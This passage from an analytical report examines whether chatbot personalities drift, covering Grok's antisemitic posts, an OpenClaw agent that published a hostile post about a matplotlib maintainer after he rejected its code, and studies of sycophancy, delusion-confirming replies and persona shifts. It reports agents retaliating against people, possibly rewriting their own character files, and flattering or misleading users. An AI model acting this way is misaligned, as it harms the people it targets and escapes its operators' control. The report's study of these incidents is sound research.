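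In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Users' behaviour seemed to matter more this time. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as saying on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". One could read this as a repeat of the Tay incident, with provocative users triggering a lasting change to an extremist character.

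xAI's investigation found a different starting point. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, the company changed some code that prepared material for Grok. The change brought back old instructions about how to interpret users' posts, and they stayed active for 16 hours, until the middle of the next afternoon. xAI then removed the code and published its new system prompt. In the apology quoted by iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model".

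If that is correct, the users and the code both contributed, because users supplied hateful posts and the old instructions made Grok more likely to follow them. Provoking Grok would have affected the reply to that provocation, but the behaviour kept appearing for different people because xAI's software kept inserting the same instructions.

Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had already changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The antisemitic posts therefore followed two changes made within a few days, which leaves some doubt about xAI's account. Posts on X are timestamped, so outsiders could check that account by looking for a jump in such replies after 11 p.m. on July 7. A similar rate before then would suggest that the weekend's instructions were at least partly responsible.

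Musk also gave an explanation that fits poorly with the apology. In a July 12 post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he wrote that he had spent hours trying to correct Grok's extremes through the system prompt, but that there was too much "garbage" in the underlying foundation model. He may have been discussing Grok's politics in general rather than the events of July 8. Even so, if the model had a tendency towards such replies, the cause wasn't entirely independent of the model. The code could explain why the behaviour started that night, but a few old instructions may have been enough to trigger it because of how the model was trained.

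xAI had a reason to prefer the story about code, since it had just launched Grok 4 and a bad update is easier to fix than a bad model. But both the May and July explanations admit that the company had altered what Grok was told. Public complaints exposed a real fault each time. They went wrong only where they treated the fault as a personality that Grok had acquired.

### The matplotlib agent, February 2026

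Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026 he closed a code contribution from MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had reserved this task for beginners. The agent responded by researching him and publishing a hostile blog post of about 1,100 words. It later published an apology.

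One could read this incident as drift in two ways. The rejection itself may have changed the agent, or the agent may already have rewritten its own character file, SOUL.md, in a way that made a rejection enough to trigger its reaction.

The first version has little support. According to Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, the contribution, the attack and the apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the agent carried out no other attacks. On the public record, this looks like a reaction to one event. It doesn't show that the agent recovered without help, though, because the person running it told it to "act more professional" after the post drew criticism.

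The second version depends on the file, which became public when the operator came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* dates this to mid-February. The operator called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before publication. The operator also said they supervised the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". The operator's statement includes "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing.

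The published SOUL.md opens by telling the agent that it is important and "a scientific programming God". It also tells the agent to have strong opinions, support free speech and not let humans or other AIs intimidate it. It contains no order to attack anyone, and one of its rules forbids being "an asshole". Some of this is close to OpenClaw's default file, which encourages an agent to have opinions and be resourceful. The default invitation to update the file is still at the end.

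Who made the other changes is unknown. Shambaugh gives evidence for both possibilities:

- **The operator wrote them.** Several lines contain human-looking mistakes, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" The file also required the agent to tell its user about any edits. And the operator had a motive to play down their own part.
- **The agent wrote them.** The file invited it to, and many lines read like AI-written text. The operator claims not to know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" appeared or changed. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, where it could have absorbed other agents' posts.

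A misspelling suggests that the operator wrote at least one of the disputed lines. The passage headed "Champion Free Speech" spells "amendment" as "ammendment", a mistake that language models seldom make unless they are copying someone's text. The agent could have moved or expanded the operator's words later, so the misspelling doesn't show who wrote the final version.

The agent published a second copy of the file in a farewell post. It matches the operator's copy except that the last few lines are missing. But both copies came from a system the operator controlled and date from after the attack, so neither shows what the file contained a week earlier.

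Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. To support the last possibility, he cites an estimate that humans produced 54% of activity on Moltbook. This appears to be Li's figure for irregular posting, which doesn't measure how much of the activity came from humans.

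Shambaugh's 75% covers both a file that the operator wrote and one that the agent rewrote, and he doesn't estimate the two separately. His best guess is that the operator wrote some lines and the agent added others. Someone could therefore accept all his estimates and still think it unlikely that self-editing caused the attack.

Even if an investigator found an edit by the agent, they would still need to know how it had responded to criticism before the edit. The operator switched between several models from different companies, so a change in tone from one day to the next could have come from a different model reading the same file. Dated copies of SOUL.md, the agent's session logs and a record of which model was running could distinguish between these explanations. The public has the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, but no other logs.

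Wilson, Dang and colleagues cite this case as documented personality drift. The attack is well documented, but the drift is one of Shambaugh's hypotheses. Wilson and Dang's team stopped their own agents from editing character files, so their experiment couldn't show whether such edits cause drift. A reader who counts their paper as further support for the claim would be counting the same incident twice.

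Press coverage also introduced errors. In an earlier post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh wrote that Ars Technica, a technology news site, had attributed quotations to him that he never wrote. The site admitted that AI had fabricated them and withdrew the article. He also estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to the agent's post rather than to his account or the full discussion.

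The Internet Governance Project, a policy research group at Georgia Tech, is much more sceptical. It criticises a Wall Street Journal article that described the agent as bullying an engineer. It argues more generally that evidence of AI autonomy tends to disappear once researchers reveal the instructions behind an experiment. It asks which models were involved, whether a person prompted the agent to submit code and whether anyone had told it to react angrily to rejection.

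The operator's disclosure partly supports the suspicion behind those questions. A person had set the agent up to contribute code and blog about its work, and the disclosed file it ran under encouraged confrontation. But the file didn't instruct the agent to retaliate, so some evidence of autonomy remains.

In the rest of the critique, the group misunderstands what happened. The agent had submitted code to a real project, anyone could read the discussion on GitHub and the agent's blog, and Shambaugh had publicly explained why he closed the contribution. The group nevertheless treats the episode as a possible laboratory experiment, and asks whether Shambaugh was part of it and what connection he had to Anthropic. It also suggests that the coverage was part of a public relations campaign by Anthropic, but its evidence is mainly that the newspaper printed a large photograph of the company's chief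 executive and that he holds alarming views about AI. Even proof of such a campaign wouldn't show who edited the file.

The same questions give quite different answers for the five cases:

| Case | Alleged trigger | Claimed lasting change | Where it would sit | What the record shows | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Abuse from users | It adopted their views | Weights or stored phrases | Many of the worst tweets were copies made on request, with no confirmed later reuse | A "repeat after me" command, plus flaws present at launch |
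| Bing Chat | Provocation and long arguments | A hostile personality that remembered critics | Context, or saved memory if it really remembered | Tone could shift within a session; the "memory" of von Hagen came from a web search | A tendency present before launch, loaded questions and search results |
| GPT-4o | None in particular | A flattering character | Weights | The change came with an update, which OpenAI reversed within days | A developer-side change, trained partly on users' ratings |
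| Grok | Provocation by users in July; none in particular in May | An extremist character | Weights, if users had really changed it | xAI blamed a prompt change in May and 16 hours of old instructions in July | Developer-side changes, perhaps helped by the model's existing tendencies |
| Matplotlib agent | Rejection of its code, or earlier edits to its own file | A combative character | SOUL.md | One attack and an apology, with no dated versions of the file | The operator wrote the combative lines, switched models or directed the attack |

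## Rerunning an incident

Rerunning an incident means giving a model the same inputs again, usually many times, to see how often the behaviour recurs. Few viral incidents are ever rerun, although a rerun tests a claim more directly than working backwards from posts, files and company statements, as investigators did in the five famous cases.

### Why reruns are rare

Because a chatbot's replies vary by chance, sending it the same messages once proves little. Outsiders also rarely have the system prompt, the saved memories or even the whole conversation. Incident databases rely on voluntary reports, and Ezell and colleagues note that these reports usually leave out an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting.

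Companies also fix embarrassing faults quickly. Grok's old instructions were active for 16 hours, and OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update within four days. Anyone who started a rerun the following week was testing a different system.

For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Half used ChatGPT's ordinary interface, with research assistants pasting in every message by hand. The other half used the API, through which most researchers send automated requests. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and other bad behaviour through the API as in the ordinary interface. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, so no fixed correction can turn an API result into a result for the ordinary interface. The average for each model and interface comes from only 14 conversations, with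 another model playing the user.

A dull result also brings little reward. Hardly anyone would share a post reporting that a chatbot had answered normally 200 times.

### How many reruns are enough

If a behaviour has probability *p* in each rerun, and the reruns are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* reruns is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Rate of the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 20 reruns | Reruns needed for a 95% chance |
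|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% | 29 |
| 1 in 50 | 33% | 149 |
| 1 in 200 | 9.5% | 598 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 29,956 |

Failing to reproduce an incident in twenty reruns does little to debunk it. The behaviour could still occur in up to about 14% of runs, since a behaviour that common would fail to appear in twenty reruns about 5% of the time. With no hits in *n* reruns, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so 598 reruns without a hit would lower it to about 0.5%.

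Showing that a trigger makes a behaviour more common takes more reruns, because it requires estimating two rates. If the rate is 10% without the trigger and 30% with it, about 60 reruns with the trigger and 60 without give an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. If the trigger doubles the rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100, the same chance requires about 4,700 of each.

Selection can also affect reruns. Suppose a behaviour appears in 1 of every 200 runs on average, and 50 people each rerun the incident twenty times. About five of them will see the behaviour. If only those five post, the public will see five successful replications and no failures. The full record of 1,000 reruns would contain about five hits, as expected at a rate of 1 in 200.

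### A rerun designed for drift

To test for drift, an investigator has to compare copies of the conversation with and without the trigger, then check what remains after removing the trigger. For the invented gardening chatbot, which turned gloomy after its user mentioned that the company would soon retire the model, the test could go as follows.

1. **Restore the history.** The investigator loads the same model version, system prompt, settings, memories and files, with the conversation up to just before the remark about retirement. A few gardening questions, put to spare copies, show whether the restored chatbot answers as the original did.
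2. **Continue many copies.** Half of the copies receive the remark. The others receive a neutral one of similar length, perhaps that the company is moving offices. All then get the same gardening questions, and raters score the replies without knowing which remark came before them.
3. **Remove the trigger.** In some of the copies that received the remark, the investigator deletes it but keeps the chatbot's later replies. In others, the investigator deletes those replies too. If the gloom ends only in the second group, the chatbot's own earlier words were sustaining it.
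4. **Carry out the persistence check.** The investigator continues the untouched copies through many ordinary turns, then asks the same questions in new conversations on the same account, and finally on another account.

Each copy needs its own memory. If the copies share one account, the chatbot might save a note about its retirement in one copy and read it in another that was meant to run without that information.

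The results point to different places of storage:

| Place of storage | Result that points to it | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Gloom is more common after the remark but doesn't carry over into new conversations | The full history and the original model |
| Saved memory or instruction files | Gloom carries over into new conversations and stops when the investigator deletes the new memory or restores the file | Copies of the memory and files from before and after |
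| Weights | Gloom appears on other accounts with memory off and the same settings | Copies of the model from before and after, and the developer's training records |

Rerunning an incident works least well for changes to the model's weights, because replaying the conversation can't recreate a change that came from later training. Comparing two saved copies of the model can show that its behaviour changed, but not that this conversation caused the change. To show that, the developer would have to repeat the training without the conversation.

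Removing one element at a time also works for causes that users can't see. When Anthropic investigated the Claude Code complaints of 2026, it tested the system prompt with individual lines removed. One evaluation showed that the instruction to keep replies short lowered performance by 3%, a drop that weeks of testing before release had missed.

### When the original model is gone

Once a company has withdrawn or altered the model, a failed rerun is hard to interpret. The first reply may have been a fluke, the company may have fixed the fault, or the new model may respond differently to the same history. A successful rerun on a newer model is also ambiguous, because it shows only what the newer model does.

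The same conversation history can make one model respond less safely and another more cautiously. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) used a 116-turn conversation in which a researcher played a depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. The study gave five models the same test prompts after all of the conversation, its first 50 turns or none of it, and human raters scored the replies. With more history, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to respond less safely, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. Someone who reran a GPT-4o incident on GPT-5.2 Instant could easily and wrongly conclude that long delusional conversations make chatbots in general more careful.

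A rerun also needs the same version of the model, because different versions can share a name. Nicholls and colleagues tested GPT-4o as OpenAI had released it in May 2024, which was a different version from the flattering one of April 2025. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API results for GPT-5 with results from August on the same 14 opening prompts. In August the model had shown about ten times as much bad behaviour as good, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed, although the API name was the same.

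### GPT-4 and the prime numbers, 2023

An early rerun of this kind succeeded because OpenAI still offered dated versions of its models. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Many users already believed that GPT-4 had got worse, and one result seemed to prove them right. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, a drop that VentureBeat and others reported.

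Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". A model that switches from one blanket answer to the other will drop from a nearly perfect score to nearly zero on a list of primes without getting worse at mathematics. The code test had a similar flaw. It counted only output that would run without editing, so the June version lost marks for adding text around its code.

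*Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, by the original researchers, also reports a test that mixed primes and composites, in which GPT-4's accuracy was 84% in March and 51% in June. This doesn't fit the idea that both versions were only guessing. If half the numbers were prime and the March version still got 97.6% of those right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement, because Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while the March version could recognise numbers divisible by 2 or 5.

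The two teams disagreed about how to interpret a single transcript. When asked whether 19,997 is prime, the March version listed the possible factors and said that none of them divided it. Chen and his co-authors considered this correct reasoning, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought the model had claimed to check the factors without doing so.

Both teams agreed that the behaviour had changed. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the finding that the June version often ignored requests to think step by step. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general. The change was on the developer's side, and researchers had little time to study it because OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months.

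### The winter break, December 2023

Late in 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy and was refusing to finish tasks. Some suggested it had learned from its training data that people do less work in December. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported a developer's finding that answers were 5% shorter when the model was told it was December instead of May.

The developer was Rob Lynch, who had run a coding task through the API with each date. The comparison was sensible because only the date differed. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, Harvard researcher Ian Arawjo objected that Lynch's statistical test assumed the answer lengths were normally distributed when they weren't. Arawjo used a more suitable test and found no significant difference.

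This result undermines the claim but doesn't rule out a small effect. If answer lengths typically vary by about a third of their average, a test needs roughly 700 answers with each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference. Even a real 5% difference would hardly explain the complaints, because users described refusals and unfinished work.

OpenAI acknowledged the complaints at the time and said the change wasn't intentional. In February 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT should now be much less lazy (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). An improvement then couldn't confirm the winter theory, because OpenAI had been working on a fix as the season changed.

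### Allan Brooks's conversation, 2025

Over three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. He later gave the New York Times a full export of his chats, more than a million words long. DT Next carries the newspaper's article under the title *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

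The reporters gave excerpts of the conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash through their APIs. Each excerpt had fewer than 20 messages of context and ended with a message from Brooks for the model to answer. Wherever the models joined the conversation, they responded much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both models encouraged him to eat and confirmed his breakthroughs.

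Neither model had ChatGPT's weights or Brooks's saved memories, so a short stretch of the conversation was apparently enough to produce such replies. Those memories may still have helped the conversation reach that point. The article doesn't give the number of reruns or describe any test of ChatGPT itself, so the experiment can't show how likely ChatGPT was to reply as it did.

The closest thing to a test without the conversation history happened by accident, when Brooks eventually described his discoveries to Gemini in a new chat. Gemini's reply put the chance that they were real at close to zero. The article attributes the difference to Gemini's fresh start. That is plausible, but Brooks was also asking a different question, and the Gemini he used through his job may not have been the model the reporters tested.

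The export would have allowed a better experiment. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, identified an early turning point. After Brooks remarked that current mathematical models seemed too two-dimensional, ChatGPT called the observation "incredibly insightful" and its tone became more flattering. An investigator with the original model could have rerun copies of the chat from that point, replacing ChatGPT's reply with a polite but sceptical one in half of them. If the flattery still developed in those copies, the original reply was only where it first became visible.

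### Replaying 589 histories

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversations on a much larger scale. It used 589 excerpts, most no longer than 20 messages, from the chats of 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm. At each user message, a model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote one reply. Later tests left that reply out, so the models never built on their own replies.

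About 64% of the original replies came from GPT-4o. When the researchers reran GPT-4o itself, it behaved better than the original chatbots had:

| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Romantic or otherwise relational | 67.0% | 36.0% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% |

Moore and colleagues expected a drop because they had deliberately selected excerpts that showed the harmful behaviour, so these figures are not by themselves evidence that OpenAI had improved GPT-4o. Some of the harmful replies occurred by chance, and a rerun would not reliably reproduce them. In an extreme case, if 1,000 identical conversations each had a 1-in-200 chance of an alarming reply, about five would produce one. Those five would have a rate of 100% in the original record and about 0.5% in a rerun of the same model.

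The replay also lacked the original system prompts, memories and much of the earlier conversation, and it may have used a different version of GPT-4o. Replaying a random sample of excerpts from the same chats would help separate the effects of these differences from the effect of selection. Selection couldn't cause a drop in that sample, so any drop would have to come from the missing inputs, a different version or the other models in the original mix.

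The missing conversation seems to matter. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. For GPT-5.4, each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, after controlling for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. A language model scored the replies and matched human ratings about 78% of the time, which makes small differences less reliable.

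These results support the idea that drift can build up in a conversation's context, but they don't identify a trigger. The test stopped after one reply each time, so it also couldn't show whether the behaviour would have persisted.

### Faults that come and go

A rerun can fail to reproduce a real fault, even when the company itself is looking for it. In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

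One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer context windows. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. A user could therefore have had a good session and a bad session with the same model on the same day, and might have blamed the difference on something they had typed.

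Stickiness also means that reruns can't be treated as independent tries. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, twenty independent requests would have had about a 15% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. If all twenty followed the first request to the same server, the chance would have been 0.8%.

Another bug sometimes made the software drop the most probable next piece of text. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the outcome could depend on whether engineers had debugging tools on. Anthropic suspected that this bug had affected Sonnet 4 but could not reproduce it on that model. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and its standard evaluations hadn't detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

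Anthropic had similar trouble in 2026 with the bug that made Claude Code forgetful after an idle hour. An internal experiment and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning made the bug hard to reproduce, and the company took more than a week to find the cause. InfoQ reported that many of the company's staff were also using different builds from the public. An outsider rerunning a bad session through the API would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in Claude Code.

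## Evidence that does not depend on publicity

A company can sample conversations from its own records without waiting for a user to notice something odd. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rates from such samples. Unlike counts of posts on X, these rates have a denominator. However, many of the figures describe the user's state, so they don't measure drift, which is a change in the chatbot's behaviour.

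### A week of Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a comparison with human ratings, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level. That is a loose standard, because it counts a "severe" rating as agreement when a person chose "moderate". The screening kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem.

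The severe ratings mix the chatbot's behaviour with the user's:

| Measure | Typical severe case | Mainly describes | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | Chatbot | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically hands moral judgements to the chatbot | User | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
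| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | User | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | User | About 1 in 300 |

Of the three kinds of distortion, reality distortion is the most relevant to drift, but a chatbot that confirms a delusion in both its first reply and its last hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues therefore also grouped similar conversations and had Opus judge from a summary of each group whether the distortion grew over the course of the conversations. Reality distortion mostly escalated, while the other two kinds were mostly stable.

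The escalation could be drift in the conversation's context. But users often built on the chatbot's confirmations and brought it more extreme claims, so a chatbot with a constant tendency to agree would produce the same pattern. The researchers also noticed that the summaries did not always match the conversations.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe distortion of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations. These are risks per conversation, which a list of viral incidents can't provide. The risk was higher for emotional subjects, as the famous cases also suggest. However, people seldom ask a chatbot to make moral judgements for them while fixing a bug, so the difference could come from what they ask for and doesn't show that emotional talk changes the chatbot.

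One week is too short to show a slow trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over that period, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

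The rise took several months, so new model releases, which are developer-side changes, can't fully explain it. A shift towards riskier topics can't either, because rates also rose within those topics. The people giving feedback may have changed. For example, if better models led to fewer complaints about basic failures, emotional conversations would make up a larger share of the remaining feedback. People chose whether to leave these ratings, so this part of the study is again open to selection bias.

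The ratings also suggest that users sometimes like harmful behaviour, which makes them less likely to report it. Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential than to conversations in general. Approval was above average even when a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, which many of them said they regretted.

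Privacy limits also confined the study to single conversations, so the researchers couldn't check whether a chatbot that had confirmed someone's delusion did so again in a new chat.

### Distressed users and poor replies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives separate figures for users and for the model. The first two columns below show estimates of how many users and messages showed signs of a problem. The last column shows the estimated fall in replies that didn't fully meet OpenAI's standards, compared with the version of GPT-5 released on August 15, 2025.

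| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages | Fall in substandard replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including suicidal thoughts) | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Of 800 million users, 0.07% is 560,000 people a week. Even if ChatGPT never made anyone's condition worse, journalists could still find plenty of alarming conversations.

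The last column describes a real change in behaviour, but OpenAI caused it by retraining the model and adding safeguards. The changes in GPT-4o and Grok also came from their developers.

OpenAI doesn't give the rate of substandard replies before the update, so a 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. On a set of difficult mental health conversations, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92%, but the company chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong and warns that the results don't represent ordinary traffic. It also wrote the standards and had an interest in reporting an improvement. Outside clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and preferred the new model's to GPT-4o's, though they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

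Measuring rare conditions is difficult even for a company with access to every message. Suppose that one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million messages, it would flag 90 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. The share of messages flagged would be about 11 times the true rate, and about 92% of the flags would be wrong. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges the same problem and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

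OpenAI also tested long conversations that it had selected as likely to fail, and estimates that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in them. This is evidence about drift within a conversation, but not about what happens in the next one.

### Which conversations move a model

Researchers can control what a model reads in an experiment, and with an open model they can also look inside it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did both in *The Assistant Axis*, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing a reply. They then subtracted the average activations across the characters from the average for the model's normal replies. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it shows how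 closely the model's internal state resembles its normal one.

Another language model then played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to normal when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern was the same in all three models, and with three different models playing the user.

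The kinds of message that caused the most drift would be familiar from viral screenshots. Some disclosed emotional pain, and others pressed the model to describe its inner experience or to stop hiding behind its training. Checklists, technical questions and editing requests kept the models close to their normal behavior. The famous cases may therefore be good evidence of which subjects cause drift, even though they make it seem more common than it is.

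These shifts may not last. The content of the latest user message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message. If so, much of what they call persona drift would end when the user changed the subject.

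Their analysis can't rule out that drift builds up over a long conversation, because the latest message depends on earlier ones. A user who has received ten mystical replies will probably write a more mystical eleventh message. A better test would ask the model the same plain question after a therapy conversation and after a coding one.

Ding and colleagues did something similar and found clear shifts in manner during coding work. This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, but both results may be right. Lu and colleagues measured replies about code in conversations of at most 15 turns, whereas Ding and colleagues asked about things like favourite programming languages late in much longer sessions. A model could keep writing code normally while becoming more likely to claim a favourite language.

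A shift along the axis can affect safety. When Lu and colleagues had models adopt a character and then asked them a harmful question, models that had moved further from normal tended to give more harmful answers (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The character also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel that was about equally far from normal. In another experiment, the researchers kept the activations from moving too far from normal, which cut harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without reducing performance on tests of ability. This suggests that the shift helps cause the harmful replies.

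### Complete logs from people who were harmed

Logs donated by people who believe a chatbot harmed them contain far more of the conversation than viral screenshots do. Unlike random samples, however, they come from people for whom something had gone badly wrong.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. Some volunteered through a survey about harm from chatbots, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. Several had already appeared in prominent news stories. The researchers excluded logs with no evidence of delusions, so the collection can't show how conversations that lead to delusions differ from those that don't.

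The 19 people showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, while OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of ChatGPT messages. The definitions differ, but most of this 1,550-fold gap must come from who is in the sample.

The logs record the order of messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it in the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. The user's romantic talk is therefore a plausible trigger for these responses. But three messages are too few to show a lasting change, and the chatbot may already have been flirting before the user did.

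The researchers also report that messages expressing romantic interest predict that the rest of the conversation will be more than twice as long. This shows that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations, but it doesn't establish that romance keeps people talking. The calculation compares messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through. If a conversation has *L* messages and a fraction *r* of them have passed, *L* × (1 − *r*) remain, so for a given *r*, a longer remainder means a longer conversation. As Moore and colleagues acknowledge, romantic talk could promote heavy use or result from it.

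The most useful finding for the study of drift is that some users carried a chatbot's personality from one conversation to the next themselves. One user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into a series of new conversations, revising it along the way. The chatbot told the user that this had produced "emergent behavior". Other participants also invented rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot into new sessions and to check that it was still the same one. The personality persisted because these users kept reintroducing it, though to them it must have seemed to survive from chat to chat.

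People who didn't donate their logs have this habit too. In ordinary Claude conversations with severe signs of attachment, Sharma and colleagues found users who kept "memory files" and similar systems to maintain a companion's identity across sessions. A persistence check therefore has to cover what the user typed or uploaded at the start of each new conversation, as well as the provider's saved memories.

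Gemini 3 Flash labelled the messages, and its agreement with human raters was only moderate (a kappa of 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the raters). People then checked every message it had flagged for violent or suicidal thoughts, and rejected 51 of the 133 flags for violent thoughts and 12 of the 81 for suicidal thoughts. Human checking is practical for a few hundred messages, but much harder for a sample of millions whose writers expect privacy.

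### How long the changes lasted

Few of these studies included a persistence check:

| Study | What the researchers examined | Did they test persistence? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations | No, they saw each conversation in isolation |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT traffic and difficult test conversations | No, only reliability within long conversations |
| Lu and colleagues | Simulated conversations of up to 15 turns | No |
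| Moore and colleagues | Donated logs, some covering months | No, though some users carried a persona into new chats |
| Ding and colleagues | Copies of 57 long sessions | Partly, by checking whether the shift survived a summary or a reminder |
| Tallam | An agent with an editable character file and memories | Yes, by restoring the file and measuring what remained |

Moore and colleagues also cite Geng and colleagues (2025), who found that models' answers to a moral dilemma and their use of tools changed substantially after ten rounds of discussion. This is further evidence that models change within a context, but not that the change persists after the context ends.

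Tallam's small test is the clearest check of persistence in an agent with memory. The experiment on biased memories and tool settings doesn't show which events in ordinary use would lead an agent to store a biased memory, because the researchers supplied the memories themselves.

The evidence for drift within a long conversation is fairly good, and there is some evidence that saved text can carry a change beyond it. None of these studies shows a single dramatic event permanently changing a deployed chatbot, but they could easily have missed such a change because most collected no data after the conversation ended.

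### Estimating behaviour too rare to observe

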